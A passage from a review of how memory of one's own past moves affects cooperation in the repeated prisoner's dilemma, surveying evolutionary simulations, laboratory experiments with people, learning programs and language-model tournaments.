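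Remembering one's own move still helps deterministic strategies. Zagorsky and colleagues let all 26 deterministic strategies with at most two internal states compete. From random starting mixtures with b = 3 and 5% errors, 77% of populations settled on a mixture that was about 83% Forgiver, while 18% ended at Grim and 5% at ALLD. At b = 2, Forgiver led in only 33% of cases. Forgiver uses the memory of its own move to retaliate once and then stop, which a deterministic reactive strategy cannot do. Stochastic reactive strategies such as GTFT can forgive at random instead, but the study included no stochastic strategies. GTFT also needs a smaller benefit than Forgiver. At 5% errors in the infinite game, the GTFT equilibrium exists from about b = 1.1c, while Forgiver resists ALLD only if b is more than about 2.3c.

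Park and colleagues did not simulate a separate reactive population, so their results don't show how much cooperation reactive players would reach when taking turns. In their simulations of finite games with 25 expected rounds, the simultaneous game again led to more cooperation than the alternating one, and the same kinds of strategy evolved as in the infinite game. This held for games of at least ten rounds. In shorter games, cooperation rarely evolved, whether players moved simultaneously or took turns.

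## What people, learning programs and language models do

Researchers running an experiment see only the players' moves and have to infer their strategies, including how much they remember, which a theorist specifies in a model. A player who cooperates after CC but defects after DC must be using their own last move, because the partner cooperated both times. Researchers can make this comparison only if both outcomes occur. If two cooperative players never make mistakes, every round is CC, and ALLC, TFT, Grim and WSLS produce identical moves.

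### People whose moves can fail

Execution errors produce the other outcomes, and Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber added them to a laboratory game in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). At Harvard, 384 people played donation games, changing partners after each game. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner received 3, 4, 5 or 8. Another round followed with probability 7/8, so games lasted eight rounds on average. The computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8 and told the player who chose the move, but not the partner. For the benefit of 8 points, the researchers also ran games with an error rate of 1/16 and games without errors.

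To estimate strategies, they listed 20 candidates and assumed that each person used one of them throughout the last four games, apart from occasional slips. They then calculated which mix of candidates made the observed moves most likely. Eleven strategies had a share clearly above zero in at least one treatment. The table groups them and gives their shares in percent.

| | b = 4c, no errors | b = 4c, ε = 1/16 | b = 4c, ε = 1/8 | b = 2.5c, ε = 1/8 | b = 2c, ε = 1/8 | b = 1.5c, ε = 1/8 |
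|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative moves | 78 | 82 | 59 | 61 | 49 | 32 |
| ALLD | 7 | 5 | 23 | 14 | 17 | 29 |
| ALLC | 24 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| TFT, opening with either move | 23 | 9 | 7 | 14 | 6 | 33 |
| TFT variants with longer memory | 15 | 74 | 44 | 35 | 21 | 12 |
| Grim | 15 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 7 | 14 |
| Lenient Grim | 16 | 9 | 16 | 26 | 46 | 12 |

The tit-for-tat (TFT) variants respond only to the partner's last two or three moves. The most common are tit-for-two-tats and tit-for-three-tats, which defect after the partner defects two or three times in a row, respectively. Lenient Grim players defect forever after two or three consecutive rounds in which at least one player defects.

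WSLS is missing from the table because almost nobody used it. With all 20 candidates included, its share was 2% at b = 4c and ε = 1/16, which is within the margin of error, and zero in every other treatment. At b = 4c it is an equilibrium even at the higher error rate, where its threshold is about b = 3c. But Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that a WSLS player would have averaged 25.4 points per game against these subjects, compared with 29.7 for tit-for-two-tats. Part of the reason is that 23% of the subjects always defected, and a WSLS player cooperates with such a partner about every other round.

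Errors made people look further back at their partner's moves. In games without errors, 54% of subjects fitted ALLD, ALLC or TFT, which use at most the partner's last move. The share fell to 14% at an error rate of 1/16 and was 36% at 1/8. After a partner's first defection, subjects went on cooperating 42% of the time without errors, 77% at 1/16 and 66% at 1/8. Many wrote afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident. In a regression, the partner's move two rounds earlier affected the next choice when there were errors but had no detectable effect without them.

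Noise does not always have this effect. Fudenberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) in which players saw only a noisy number that reflected both moves. Most players used trigger strategies with one round of memory.

There is weaker evidence that people react to their own moves. Grim and lenient Grim respond to defections by either player, so people using them should count their own accidental defections toward the number that ends cooperation. The two strategies' combined share at b = 4c was 31% without errors, 12% at ε = 1/16 and 20% at ε = 1/8. The standard errors are large, at 8 and 9 points for the two main components of the 31%. The combined share reached 53% at b = 2c. None of the 20 candidate strategies defected permanently in response to the partner's defections alone. The estimation would probably count people who did so as Grim players, so these shares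 may overstate how many subjects reacted to their own moves.

Wedekind and Milinski (1996) found that people seldom cooperated after DC and took this as evidence for WSLS. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that the same people also seldom cooperated after DD, which fits Grim better. Under either interpretation, the players' choices depended on their own last move.

Fudenberg and colleagues' list of candidate strategies contained no stochastic ones. When they ran their method on simulated players using generous tit-for-tat, it classified them as tit-for-three-tats. They then added stochastic strategies to the list, and most of the leniency still appeared to come from longer memory, though they describe this as a first step. In the noisy treatments, the estimated chance that a person departed from their own strategy was between 9% and 12% per move, in addition to the errors the computer imposed.

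Cooperation matched the theory fairly well. At b = 1.5c, where ALLD is the only equilibrium, people cooperated in 32% of moves. At the three higher benefits, where cooperative equilibria exist, they cooperated in 49% to 61%. The formula for reactive strategies gives a threshold for cooperative equilibria of b = 1.52c, just above the lowest benefit in the experiment.

Cooperation at b = 2c and 2.5c does not by itself show that people use more than one round of memory. Fudenberg and colleagues also took it as a sign of longer memory because neither TFT nor WSLS is an equilibrium at those benefits, but GTFT is, with g = 0.24 and 0.39, and so is the memory-one version of Grim, whose threshold is 1.6c. The direct evidence that people responded to moves two rounds back is more convincing.

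Tit-for-two-tats is not an equilibrium in any of the treatments, but few subjects seem to have exploited it. At b = 4c, the best exploitative strategy would have earned only 0.2% more than tit-for-two-tats. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one repeat of the study in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. Camerer and colleagues (2016) ran it, and the atlas records it as successful.

### People in shorter and longer games

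Fudenberg and colleagues kept δ fixed and varied the errors. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) instead varied δ in games without errors. Its games lasted two or four rounds on average, and mutual cooperation earned each player 32, 40 or 48 points. Fudenberg and colleagues later reanalyzed these data with their own list of candidate strategies. Shares are again in percent.

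| Reward for mutual cooperation | Expected rounds | ALLD | TFT, opening with either move | TFT variants with longer memory | Grim and lenient Grim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 4 | 66 | 23 | 11 | 0 |
| 40 | 2 | 76 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| 40 | 4 | 11 | 29 | 57 | 4 |
| 48 | 2 | 49 | 28 | 17 | 4 |
| 48 | 4 | 0 | 55 | 15 | 28 |

Doubling the expected length greatly reduced unconditional defection. Most people who did not always defect used strategies that respond only to the partner. Grim strategies became common only in the longer games with the highest reward. This only weakly supports the idea that remembering one's own move becomes more useful as games get longer. It rests on one treatment out of three, and Grim and TFT can barely be told apart in games without errors.

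In the same experiment, cooperation declined with experience in treatments where it could not be an equilibrium. The survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pooled data from many such experiments and found that cooperation is more likely when an equilibrium can support it.

The continuation probability in these games sets both how long people expect to play and how much future payoffs count compared with present ones. Experimenters can separate the two, for example by shrinking the payoffs in later rounds. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several such designs and found that, with the same discount rate, people who expected longer games defected more and used Grim less, although only the discount rate matters in the standard theory.

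None of these experiments varied the error rate and the expected length together. A more recent experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) kept δ at 0.8 and showed players signals of the other's move that were right 90% of the time. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports that when the players could also chat before every round, nearly all of them used lenient, forgiving strategies.

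The laboratory experiments do not test the boundary that Sun and colleagues calculated, beyond which reactive strategies help cooperation more than memory-one strategies do. For games of ten rounds, that boundary lies at an error rate above 40%, so the eight-round games with an error rate of 1/8 were probably well inside the region that favors memory-one strategies. The people in those games also mostly responded to several of their partner's moves, so their strategies were neither reactive-one nor memory-one.

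### Learning programs

Kasberger and colleagues (2026), as summarized by Anwar and Georgalos, compared people with Q-learning programs, which estimate from experience the payoff of each move in each situation. They varied the continuation probability and the reward for cooperating. The same economic factors influenced people and programs, but the programs cooperated less when cooperation was risky. When the same two programs kept playing each other, they rarely used Grim and instead sustained cooperation with WSLS and with a cycling rule called win-shift, lose-shift, which people hardly ever use.

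Kasberger and colleagues estimated the programs' strategies with the same type of method that researchers use for people. They found WSLS among the programs, so a flaw in the method is unlikely to explain why WSLS is nearly absent from the human data.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, studied a simpler learner that can use only reactive strategies. Each of 2,500 learners starts with random values of p and q and plays the infinite donation game against everyone, with b = 1 and c = 0.5. It then works out which small change in p and q would raise its average payoff fastest and moves in that direction. Its learning rate determines how far it moves. All learners update at the same time.

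The error rate ε is 0.001, which keeps p and q between 0.001 and 0.999. The errors make the opening moves irrelevant, and they also affect learning, because p matters only when a partner cooperates. Defectors who cooperate only by mistake do so once in a thousand rounds, so a learner among them lowers q 999 times as fast as p.

A learner gains by cooperating more only if its partners' p − q exceeds c/b, as in the equilibrium analysis. In the random starting population, p − q averages zero, so at first every learner gains by cooperating less.

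When all learners had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up playing ALLD. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, it ended up playing GTFT with q close to 0.5. Two GTFT players earn 0.499 per round, almost the maximum of 0.4995, while two ALLD players earn 0.0005.

When learning rates differ, fast learners quickly become defectors, while slow learners that started with a high p have hardly changed. The slow learners then mostly meet defectors, so their q falls but they keep most of their p, and they end up close to TFT. When learning rates are equal, all learners lower p and q together during the early decline, and too few highly reciprocal players remain.

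A few highly reciprocal players can have a large influence, because two of them return each other's cooperation many times. For a learner with p = 0.9 and q = 0.001, Wolfe and Plotkin's formula implies that one partner with the same strategy raises p about 41 times as strongly as one ALLD partner lowers it.

Wolfe and Plotkin checked this explanation by changing the learning rates once everyone's forgiveness had collapsed. A population that had started with varied rates still reached GTFT when they gave all learners the same low rate. A population that had started with equal rates still went to ALLD when they then varied the rates. After a random disturbance of GTFT, populations with varied rates returned to cooperation in all 500 simulations, whereas those with equal rates never did.

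A population with equal learning rates also reached strategies close to GTFT when small random noise was added to the learning steps, but a single pair of noisy learners still ended in mutual defection.

This study shows that reactive learners can reach nearly full cooperation without using their own last moves, but it does not show whether memory-one learners would do better. Wolfe and Plotkin call the restriction to reactive strategies a limitation and mention that extortionate strategies, which are possible with memory-one strategies, could change the result. They varied the population size, the benefit and the spread of learning rates, but ran the main simulations only at an error rate of 0.001. GTFT remains a possible resting point up to an error rate of 25% when b = 2c, but learners might not reach it when mistakes are that common. The game is also infinite, so the simulations do not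 test short games.

### Language models

Language models can use more than one round of memory, since the prompt usually contains the history of the game. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in tournaments against ten fixed strategies, including TFT, GTFT, Grim and WSLS. Each tournament began with two copies of every player, and the more successful ones became more common over five phases. The payoffs were Axelrod's. The prompt stated the chance that the game would end after each round (10%, 25% or 75%) and listed up to 20 past moves. The table shows how often two models cooperated.

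| Chance of ending | Expected rounds | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 4 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 1.3 | 2% | 96% |

TFT's threshold for these payoffs, a δ of 2/3, is met in the first two tournaments but not in the last, the 75% tournament. Gemini cooperated less in that one, and by the end only Gemini and a version of TFT that opens with defection had survived. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more and was eliminated. Two older models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, differed in a similar way. When the chance of ending rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 63% to 47%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed at about 80%.

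Each tournament ran only once, so the survival results could partly be luck. The models were mostly small and are now several generations old.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also measured how often each model cooperated after CC, CD, DC and DD, which gives the four memory-one probabilities. They describe Gemini as ready to retaliate and to exploit cooperative partners. Claude 3 Haiku, which took part in a separate tournament, often cooperated both after being exploited and after defecting itself.

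Even different probabilities after CC and DC, or after CD and DD, would not prove that a model's choice depends on its own last move. The measure pools all opponents, and a model reaches DD mainly against those who defect a lot. In their written explanations, the models often tried to infer the opponent's strategy from the whole history. A low rate of cooperation after DD may therefore be a response to the opponent's play over many rounds.

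Other studies classify the models' play by named strategy, and their results differ. Anwar and Georgalos had people play against GPT-5.2 in games with δ = 0.8 and no errors, and estimated that TFT described the model best in every treatment. This estimate is better supported in the treatment without chat than in those with chat, because people cooperated in only 49% of rounds without chat and so gave the model many defections to respond to. The fit was still imperfect, because the model punished defections for longer than people did. According to *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), 46.5% of the play of Llama 3.1 405B matched WSLS, the highest share of any single strategy in the four models tested.

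These labels depend on which strategies are included as candidates. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) matches play only to ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS. A model playing Grim would differ from TFT only after DC, from WSLS only after DD and from ALLD only after CC, so it could receive any of these three labels, depending on which outcomes came up most often.

*CoopEval* (2026) reports the models' moves only by the co-player's previous move, so its figures cannot show whether a model's own previous move also matters. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) separates the two influences, for both people and models in groups, by estimating how likely a player is to cooperate given their own last move and the level of cooperation among their neighbors.

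How researchers present the game can matter as well. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a test that uses ten-round games with fixed payoffs and varies the persona, the wording of the instructions and the format of the remembered history. The history format bears directly on memory, because a model may respond differently to its own past moves if the prompt presents them differently. If the program still cannot read an answer after one retry, it counts the answer as a defection. These failures act like execution errors that always result in defection, and the partner cannot tell that the defection was unintended.

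Few studies vary the expected length as widely as Payne and Alloui-Cros did. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compared games of exactly 50 rounds with games that had a 5% chance of ending after each round and so lasted 20 rounds on average. Both lengths are far greater than those at which reactive strategies should have the advantage. Anwar and Georgalos cite findings that two earlier models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, responded little to changes in the continuation probability.

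None of these studies made the models' own moves fail at a chosen rate. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* added execution noise to test the program that recognizes strategies, and *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* included it in the theoretical strategies used for comparison. An experimenter could reverse a model's moves at random, as Fudenberg and colleagues did with people's. That would show how a model responds after defecting by accident, which otherwise almost never happens with a cooperative model such as GPT-5.2.
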